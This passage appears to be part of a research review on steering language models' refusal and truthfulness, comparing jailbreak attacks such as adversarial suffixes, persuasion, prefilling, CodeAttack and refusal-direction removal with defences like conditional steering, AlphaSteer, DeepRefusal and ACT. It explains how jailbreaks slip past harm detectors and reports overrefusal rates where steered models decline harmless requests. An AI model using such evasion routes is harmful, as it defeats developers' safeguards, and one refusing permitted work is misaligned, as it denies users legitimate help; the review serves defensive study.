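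At the end of the user's text, the model's activations for harmful requests that it went on to accept were similar to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they were similar to those for harmless requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The closing markers after the user's text evidently matter for refusal. Without them, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

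Zhao and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction at each position, one for harm and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusal rates reached 94% with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

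One experiment tested whether the harm and refusal directions do different things by following each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a natural way to begin a refusal. Adding the harm direction switched the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good causal evidence that the harm direction changes how the model classifies a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the classification, because that direction could make "No" so likely that a change wouldn't show in the answer. A better test would use answer words unrelated to refusal.

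The distinction helps explain overrefusal. Steering studies usually build refusal vectors from activations at the end of the prompt, which mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. Adding such a vector can make a model refuse without any sign of harm, as when the plain refusal vector in *AlphaSteer* made two models decline almost every harmless question.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether successful jailbreaks hid the harmfulness of the request. They compared each request's activations at the end of the user's text with those of harmful and harmless requests, averaged the similarity score over the layers, and classified the request as harmful if it was closer to the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreaks classified as harmful.

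| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Attack templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91 | 100 | 65 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 54 | 75 |

In most of these cases the model had represented the harm and complied anyway, so a failure to detect the harm can't be the whole explanation. Persuasion more often made the model represent the request as harmless. A steering method that acts only when the activations indicate harm would therefore miss many persuasion attacks. These figures describe only what the activations contained, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether restoring the refusal signal would have stopped each attack.

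### How training changes refusal and steering

How developers trained a model to refuse may partly explain why the same steering recipe can work in one model and ruin another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate good replies. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. ORPO, a form of preference training, shows the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt.

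They measured attack success on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and on 420 from StrongREJECT, which covers seven classes of request, from direct questions to role-play and encoding. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. They measured overrefusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest by searching the replies for common refusal phrases. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Overrefusal |
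|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
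| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the strongest protection on WildJailbreak in all three models, though each ORPO model refused about a third of the harmless prompts. The comparison between methods is not quite fair, because ORPO's results may partly reflect its training data. Both forms of SFT used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, while ORPO needed pairs of replies and used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

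To find out which parts of each model produce refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation at one layer with the one from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model moved from refusing towards complying:

effect = (patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

An effect of 1 means the replacement made the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt, and 0 means it changed nothing. The same test can be applied to individual attention heads and to the small network in each layer. In Llama, the component that mattered most after SFT was one attention head at layer 30, which suppressed refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented SFT, it was the small network at layer 31, which supported refusal (+0.90). In Gemma after SFT or ORPO, all the tested components had similar effects, between 0.24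 and 0.47. These causal results show that training changes the mechanism as well as the refusal rate.

Nguyen and colleagues then steered the models towards refusal and tested them on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. In Gemma after reasoning-augmented SFT, steering cut attack success by 18.8 points at the layers where the refusal direction is largest and by 5.8 points at the layers where patching had the most effect. After ordinary SFT, the cuts were 8 and 4.6 points. They conclude that steering works better at layers that detect harm than at layers that produce the refusal. However, the two sets of layers also differ in depth, and activations are larger at later layers. The same steering strength therefore changes later activations proportionally less, which may explain some of the gap.

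The difference after SFT was even larger for Qwen, with cuts of 28.2 and 10.8 points. But Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, collapsed under steering at the more effective layers. If its replies had become incoherent, Llama Guard would probably have labelled many of them safe, so the larger cut may not mean the model became safer.

Steering hurt Llama's general ability most. On 200 MMLU questions, its three trained versions scored between 28.5% and 35.5% without steering, between 11.5% and 24.5% at strength 5, and at most 4% at strength 10. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so scores this low mean the model had stopped producing usable answers. Gemma's scores barely changed. Refusal and general ability appear to share more of the same directions in Llama, although a proportionally stronger push in Llama would also produce this drop.

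Steering a single attention head did not reliably improve safety in either Llama or Gemma. This is expected in Gemma, where many components contribute about equally and the others can make up for a change in one. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three training methods produces refusal that is at once spread over many components, separable from general ability, and correctable with a small edit. Their link between these mechanisms and particular attacks is more tentative. For example, models that relied on attention heads were more vulnerable to role-play, but training had also changed many other things.

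### Truth directions after a change of wording

Negation gives the clearest example of a truth direction that follows a surface feature. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested it on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, giving an AUC close to 0. These layers probably represent whether the city and country belong together, and a matching pair makes a plain statement true but a negated one false.

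The problem went away in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse dominated. *Truth is Universal* had described truth as needing two directions based on layer 12 alone. A truthfulness vector built from plain statements at an early layer might therefore push the model the wrong way on negated ones, while a vector from a later layer might not. Poulis and colleagues did not test steering or examine the models' answers.

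*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found that truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to MMLU and TriviaQA.

Truth directions also depend on the format of the input. When Poulis and colleagues put a question about correctness before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Differently worded questions produced very similar directions, so whether the prompt asks for a judgement seems to matter more than its exact wording. According to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements work quite well on short conversations that end with the lie, but very poorly on longer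 ones where the lie comes earlier.

In all these cases, a probe trained on one format was tested on another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* instead trained new probes on the altered text to test whether the information is still there. It covers ten models and changes statements by adding typos or punctuation, rearranging the words, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. It measures how unusual the altered text is using perplexity, which is high when a model gives the text a low probability.

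Probes on Llama 3.1 8B initially separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less probable, even with a new probe. It fell about as steeply on questions the model normally answers correctly. This suggests that the model often fails to work out whether a badly garbled statement is true, which steering can't fix. The information may instead sit elsewhere in the prompt, where the probes would miss it because they read only the last token, which some of the changes affect directly.

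Translation doesn't fit the paper's claim that truth representations depend on resemblance to the training text, because it lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation does fit, since it hardly changed perplexity or, with a new non-linear probe, the AUC. Together with the reversed rankings in Llama's early layers, the negation result suggests that negating a statement moves the truth information without destroying it. A vector that fails on negated text would then be missing information the model still has, whereas on garbled text the model itself might have lost the information. The paper's figures for the rate of decline don't show how much typos reduce accuracy. The paper calls them standardised slopes, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor.

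### Reading truth and controlling it

Even if a probe still separates true statements from false ones on perturbed inputs, its direction may not work for steering the model's truthfulness. The probe can rely on any difference between the two groups, but steering works only if the vector changes something that later layers use.

Suppose true and false answers differ by 2 along a and by 1 along b. The spread within each group (the standard deviation) is 2 along a and 0.25 along b, and later layers use only a. If a and b vary independently, the best linear probe weights each by its difference divided by its variance:

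w = (2 / 2², 1 / 0.25²) = (0.5, 16)

The probe relies almost entirely on b, where the groups barely overlap. A push of length one along the probe's direction changes a by just 0.03, while a push of the same length along the difference in means, (2, 1), changes it by 0.89. In this example, the probe's direction is excellent for detection but nearly useless for steering. Even when later layers do use a direction that a probe can read, steering along it can fail. Under the rule that depended on x × y, for example, raising x changes nothing when y is 0.

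Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three chat models, using a series of directions that runs from a probe of this kind to the difference in means. They adjusted the steering so that every direction had equally large side effects. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that detected best. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

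*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that have a large effect on later layers. With this restriction, median steering scores rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently relied on information that the models hardly used. Both studies changed the activations and measured the result, so there is causal evidence for the gap between reading and control, at least on clean prompts.

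Probe directions sometimes steer truthfulness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) built a direction for correctness from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. It reports a specific effect of at least four percentage points in all six models. However, it uses a crude measure of correctness, counting an answer as correct if it shares more words with the reference list of correct answers than with the list of incorrect ones. By contrast, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a correctness direction, and none consistently made answers more accurate. Those tests were small and used an unusual type of model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly.

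The effect of a truthfulness vector can also depend on how certain the model was before steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards treating the answer as unknown on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscore ones. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had been wrong and uncertain, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had been wrong and confident. Confident errors may lie further from the boundary, like the reworded request that fell one unit short, or steering may have less effect on them. Measuring the change in log-odds would distinguish these two explanations. Steering rarely replaced a wrong answer with the right one, even when the model could have produced the right one, so most of the benefit came from declining to answer.

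## Tests of steering designed to withstand attacks

Researchers have tried three main ways to make steering withstand attacks: steering only when a detector recognises a harmful prompt, learning a shift that depends on the activation, and training the model's weights so that it needs no steering at run time. All three have sharply reduced attack success in tests. But few of those tests used attackers who adapted to the defence, and several defences made models refuse more harmless requests. The newest defences have not yet been shown to work against prompts in encodings such as Base64.

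### Steering only when a detector fires

A plain refusal vector pushes harmless prompts towards refusal too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which is to steer only when the prompt meets a condition. In its simplest form, this means

h′ = h + g(h)·α·v

where g(h) is 1 if a detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. The detector might, for example, measure the activation's position along a direction associated with harm and fire above a threshold. Prompts below the threshold pass through unchanged.

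A defence that steers only when a detector flags an attack is only as robust as that detector. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time without steering and 5% of the time with it. If the detector catches 90% of attacks, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. If rewording the attacks cuts detection to 50%, the rate rises to 32.5%, even though the steering vector works as well as before. The detector uses the same activations that the rewording changes. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest, for example, that a detector based on signs of harm would miss many persuasion attacks.

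*AlphaSteer* builds the detector into the shift. It learns a matrix Δ and computes h′ = h + Δh, keeping Δh close to zero for harmless activations. For example, if harmless activations have the form (x, 0), Δh can depend only on the second number. The method then shifts an attack whose activation is (5, 2), but not one disguised well enough to reach (5, 0).

*Steering Beyond the Support* tested how well *AlphaSteer*'s method works on unfamiliar attacks by training it on Mistral 7B with different sets of jailbreaks. Among these jailbreaks, GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text to append to a request. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz generate long templates automatically, PAIR and TAP use a second model to keep rewriting the request, and FewShot puts examples in the prompt. A judge model scores each reply from 0 (best) to 100 (worst) by how far it helps with the harmful request.

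| Trained on | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63 | 75 | 51 | 63 | 65 | 41 |
| GCG | 9 | 36 | 27 | 38 | 41 | 19 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8 | 2 | 24 | 37 | 38 | 17 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 37 | 16 |
| All six | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Steering still helped against unfamiliar attacks, lowering their scores by 37% to 60%. But adding a family of attacks to the training set protected the model mainly against that family. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz hardly changed the results for PAIR and TAP. The test covers one model, and the researchers who ran it were proposing a rival method.

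In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) steer the style of a model's replies to suspicious users to stop competitors from training a smaller model on them. They assume that a working detector exists and do not test one. They simulated missed detections by steering only some of the replies. The smaller model learned about as well as usual when half or fewer were steered, and clearly worse only when at least 75% were. A jailbreak defence has less room for error, because an attacker may need only one undetected prompt. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested attackers who cleaned up the replies before training. A basic paraphrasing program did not undo the protection, but a strong language model did. They leave the question of how much false alarms would harm ordinary users to future work.

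### A shift learned from simulated jailbreaks

*Steering Beyond the Support* tries to avoid relying on known attacks by simulating jailbreaks inside the model. The method starts with plainly worded harmful requests that the model refuses. It searches for directions that, when added at an early layer, cause large and consistent changes at a later one. Nobody tells the search what a jailbreak looks like, but many of the directions it finds make the model comply. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 148 out of 512 directions did so for any given request. Adding such a direction d to the activation of a refused request gives a simulated jailbroken activation:

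h_sim = h_refused + R·d

The length R has to be large enough to change the model's behaviour but small enough that the text still makes sense.

The method then trains a small network, f, that assigns a score to every activation. At run time it moves the activation uphill on f in 20 small steps, much as ODESteer does with its own function. Training makes f score refusals higher than everything else. It also makes f nearly flat around harmless activations, so that steering barely moves them, and steep around the simulated jailbroken ones, so that steering moves them a long way. Training alternates between searching for simulated activations that the current f would fail to correct and updating f to correct them.

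The table averages the attack scores over the six families. The last three columns show the percentage of harmless requests refused. These requests come from OR-Bench and are designed to resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Attack score, unsteered | *AlphaSteer* | New method | Harmless refused, unsteered | *AlphaSteer* | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 24.4 | 16.6 |
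| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 25.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 25.5 | 23.3 |

The two methods have almost equal averages, but *AlphaSteer*'s scores on Mistral are identical to those of the version trained on all six attack families, whereas the new method was trained on none of them. Performing about as well as a defence trained on the test attacks is good evidence that simulation helps with unfamiliar ones.

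The new method made the models refuse 9 to 19 percentage points more of the borderline harmless requests in OR-Bench. The increase could be larger on other borderline requests, because the training data included 500 OR-Bench examples. Taking more steps at run time lowers the attack score further but also raises the refusal rate.

The curved shape of f seems to contribute little. On Mistral, a version with a single linear correction scored 8.1 against GCG and refused 23.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 7.1 and 20.7% for the full method. The choice of training examples probably matters more. Without the search for hard examples, the simulated activations overlapped less with those of real jailbreaks, and the attack score levelled off at a worse value.

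Attackers who adapted to this defence roughly doubled its attack score, but that test used only GCG on Mistral. The paper acknowledges that its simulated activations may not cover Base64 and ciphers, and none of the six attack families it tested uses encoding. The method therefore hasn't been shown to work against encoding attacks, where plain steering looked worst.

### Training the model to rebuild its refusal

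If attackers can avoid or overpower steering, a developer with access to the model's weights might do better to change them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which damages the model's refusal signal during training so that the model learns to refuse without it.

They first find the refusal direction r, scaled to length one, using Arditi and colleagues' procedure. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while removing that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

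h′ = h − Q·M·(r · h)r

Training selects each layer with probability 0.5, then each token in a selected layer with probability 0.5. It removes the direction from the selected activations, which make up about a quarter of the total. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, after which the model has to switch to a refusal. At run time, the model works normally with nothing added.

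The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after training. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the start of a compliant reply. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that the trained model refuses.

| Model | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
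| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 → 2.0 | 87.1 → 0.2 | 86.8 → 0.4 | 92.5 → 0.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 → 6.0 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 90.4 → 36.9 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.0 → 8.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 95.8 → 0.2 | Not given | 8.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 46.0 → 0.0 | 89.6 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 0.0 | 78.9 → 0.0 | 30.5 |

Xie and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction of about 95% in attack success. CodeAttack is a serious exception, because it still succeeded against Mistral nearly three times in four. The prefilling and direction-removal results are also less impressive because the training simulated both attacks. GCG and CodeAttack did not resemble the training, so they are better tests of whether the defence generalises.

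The best evidence that removing the direction matters comes from varying the probability of removal on Llama 3. CodeAttack succeeded 46.7% of the time with no removal, 14.0% at a probability of 0.1 and 0.8% at 0.3. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 20% with no removal to 28.5% at the chosen probability of 0.5 and 49.5% at 1. On Llama 2, though, ordinary refusal training had already lowered CodeAttack's success rate to 0.4%.

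Training with one direction also protected Llama 3 against attacks that removed other refusal directions. The success rates of attacks based on two of Wollschläger and colleagues' constructions fell from 90.6% and 46.8% to zero. This is encouraging because a defence that strengthened only one of several refusal directions would leave the model vulnerable to attacks on the others.

The attacker adapted to the defence in one way, by recomputing the refusal direction on the trained model for the direction-removal attack. It is harder to judge how much the defence increases refusals of harmless requests, because Xie and colleagues compare its refusal rates with those of other defences but not with those of the original models. Ratings of general conversation on MT-Bench fell in all four models, for example from 6.9 to 5.9 in Llama 3. Most of that drop probably comes from the refusal training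 rather than the removal of the direction, because refusal training alone lowered the ratings by a similar amount in most of the models.

### DeepRefusal in five languages

Xie and colleagues also tested 440 harmful requests in each of five languages. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Chinese | French | Tamil | Marathi | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.1 → 0.5 | 22.3 → 0.2 | 20.2 → 0.5 | 29.3 → 0.5 | 28.2 → 0.7 |
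| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 → 5.2 | 18.0 → 4.6 | 4.1 → 0.2 | 11.8 → 0.5 | 4.3 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 → 4.1 | 57.3 → 4.6 | 8.9 → 3.2 | 21.4 → 5.9 | 24.6 → 5.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.1 → 2.1 | 18.9 → 0.7 | 16.6 → 1.1 | 24.6 → 3.9 | 12.1 → 0.9 |

Every rate ended at 6% or lower, even though the method used no language-specific training data. By comparison, Ivanova's Qwen model still complied with more than 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik even with an English refusal vector added, though the models, languages and ways of counting compliance all differ.

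Some of the low rates may reflect poor comprehension. Before training, Mistral gave harmful replies to 57% of the French requests but only 9% of the Tamil ones, and its safeguards were probably not better in Tamil. The comparison also lacks harmless requests in these languages, so a model that had learned to refuse unfamiliar-looking text would score just as well. Since Xie and colleagues did not run ordinary refusal training in the five languages, we can't tell how much DeepRefusal adds to it.

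### Making a jailbreak look like the plain request

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train a model to represent a disguised harmful request as it would the plain one. The method, ACT for short, uses pairs consisting of a plain request and a jailbreak that asks for the same thing. The two prompts usually share only about six tokens at the end, where the chat format closes the user's turn and opens the model's. ACT trains the model to minimise

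loss = Σ ‖h_new(jailbreak) − h_old(plain request)‖²

summed over every layer and each of those shared tokens. The old activations come from the original model, which tends to refuse the plain request. A matching term keeps activations on harmless prompts close to their original values.

This position makes sense because Zhao and colleagues found that when the model failed to refuse a harmful request, its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless requests.

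Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, on about 100 pairs each. They compared ACT with output training, which uses the same pairs but teaches the model to reproduce its reply to the plain request. They tested both methods on new requests with fixed jailbreaks, and then against an attacker trained separately for each defended model. The attacker was a language model that used reinforcement learning to learn from its successes and had 40 attempts at each request.

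| Model | Fixed attacks: undefended | ACT | Output training | Trained attacker: undefended | ACT | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 | 5 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 | 0 | 18 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 2 | 51 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74 | 11 | 14 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 | 1 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 15 |

An attacker that adapts can succeed where fixed attacks fail. On Phi-4, output training stopped every fixed attack, but the trained attacker still succeeded on 15% of requests. ACT held up better than output training in four models and equally well in the fifth.

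However, the attacks resembled ACT's training data. ACT learned from rewrites made with PAIR or in its style, and the trained attacker started from examples of the same kind. An attacker that almost never succeeds also gets little feedback to learn from, so the scores near zero may be partly due to the attacker's failure to learn. Shah and colleagues did not try gradient-based attacks such as GCG, which they note might succeed.

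ACT was much less effective against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text the model processes. With eight attempts per example, trained attackers succeeded against the ACT models in 37% to at least 96% of cases.

The jailbreak-trained ACT models lost between 2.7 and 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, in every case more than with output training. Shah and colleagues do not report how often these models refuse harmless requests. This omission is important because ACT trains a model to refuse harmful requests that are framed as innocent, which could also make it refuse requests that really are innocent.

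### Steering with the direction that training learned

Shah and colleagues then tested whether a steering vector could reproduce ACT's effect. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's at the shared tokens, averaged the differences, and added the resulting direction to the original model. They counted refusals by looking for common opening phrases.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
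|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61 | 0 |
| | 10 | 100 | 21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99 | 56 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10 | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53 | No usable result |

The direction works well only in Qwen3-8B, and even there the developer has to choose between missing two-fifths of jailbreaks and refusing one-fifth of harmless requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering stopped almost every jailbreak but also blocked more than half of the harmless requests. Many of Phi-4's replies were empty, so its figures are unreliable, and stronger steering made Gemma's output break down.

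One likely reason is that ACT can change jailbreaks a lot and harmless prompts very little, while a fixed vector moves both by the same amount. The average shift captures part of what the model learned, but not how the shift depends on the input. Shah and colleagues suspect that choosing better layers and strengths would improve the results, which is possible, since they did not search these settings thoroughly for each model.

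### Better data for the vector

Developers who want to keep a fixed vector could try to build a better one. Le and Le's vectors from reworded questions helped with some methods but were never tested against a new search. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose building the vector from the examples used to train the model to refuse. They tested this on Tülu 3 8B, whose training data is public, and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a control because it is not known to have been trained on any of the datasets.

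They built one difference-in-means vector from each of seven datasets. They subtracted each vector on harmful requests to see whether the model would comply, and added it on harmless requests to see whether the model would refuse. A prompt counted as steerable if the reply changed as intended at any strength they tried. The score is the average of two percentages: the share of harmful requests that were steerable and the share of harmless requests that were.

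| Dataset | Part of Tülu's training? | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, unused examples | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Tülu's own training data averaged 0.066 higher than the outside data, but the difference shrinks to 0.012 without Do-Not-Answer, by far the weakest dataset. The same data had a larger advantage in Llama, at 0.090, and CoCoNot examples that Tülu had not trained on worked as well as those it had. So the choice of data clearly matters, but apparently not because the model trained on it.

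Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on, for cases where the training data is secret. Vectors from the examples guessed to be most likely were at best slightly better than vectors from random examples in Tülu, by 0.009 to 0.014, and worse in Llama, by 0.058 to 0.454.

All the test prompts were ordinary English benchmark questions, so these results don't show that better data makes steering robust to changed inputs. The score also allows the steering strength to differ between prompts. If steering changed the responses to half of the prompts only at strength 4 and to the other half only at strength 8, the score would be perfect, but no single strength would work on more than half of them. Finally, the score counts compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones as successes, whereas a defence would need to make the model refuse harmful requests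 and answer harmless ones.

### Truthfulness

None of these defences is designed to keep a model truthful under attack. *Steering Beyond the Support* uses TruthfulQA only to check for side effects, and its refusal steering lowered the score by 0.4 to 2.4 points in all three models. Among the truthfulness methods covered earlier, *Steering When Necessary* and *TruthFlow* are the closest in design to the refusal defences, but it is an open question whether either would work against a search for harmful rewordings, or even after a change of language. Truthfulness may also be harder to defend this way, because there is no single safe reply to fall back on except declining to answer.

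### What the author of a prompt can control

The strongest argument for steering over prompting is that no text in a prompt can remove the added vector α·v from the model's activations. If a developer's system prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests, a user can add text telling it to ignore that instruction, and the model may obey. Ngo and Chattopadhyay give a related reason for steering style instead of requesting it in the prompt, which is that a new instruction may conflict with the many that system prompts already contain.

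A little evidence supports this advantage. Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector kept its full effect when the system prompt told the model never to refuse, but they didn't search for wording that would defeat the vector.

An attacker can defeat steering without changing the vector, because the prompt determines the activation to which the vector is added. As in the earlier example of the reworded request, a jailbreak can produce an activation so far from the refusal boundary that adding the full vector doesn't move it across. The prompt can also change how much the vector contributes, or reverse its effect. Conditional steering gives the attacker even more control, because the vector isn't added when a prompt gets past the detector.

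The developer sets both the steering and the system prompt, and a user can't remove either but can try to overcome them. Finding out which takes more effort to defeat would require running the same attack search against a steered model and a prompted one, with both set to refuse equally few harmless requests. *AlphaSteer*'s search showed that steering was better than no added defence, but it did not include a model with a protective system prompt.
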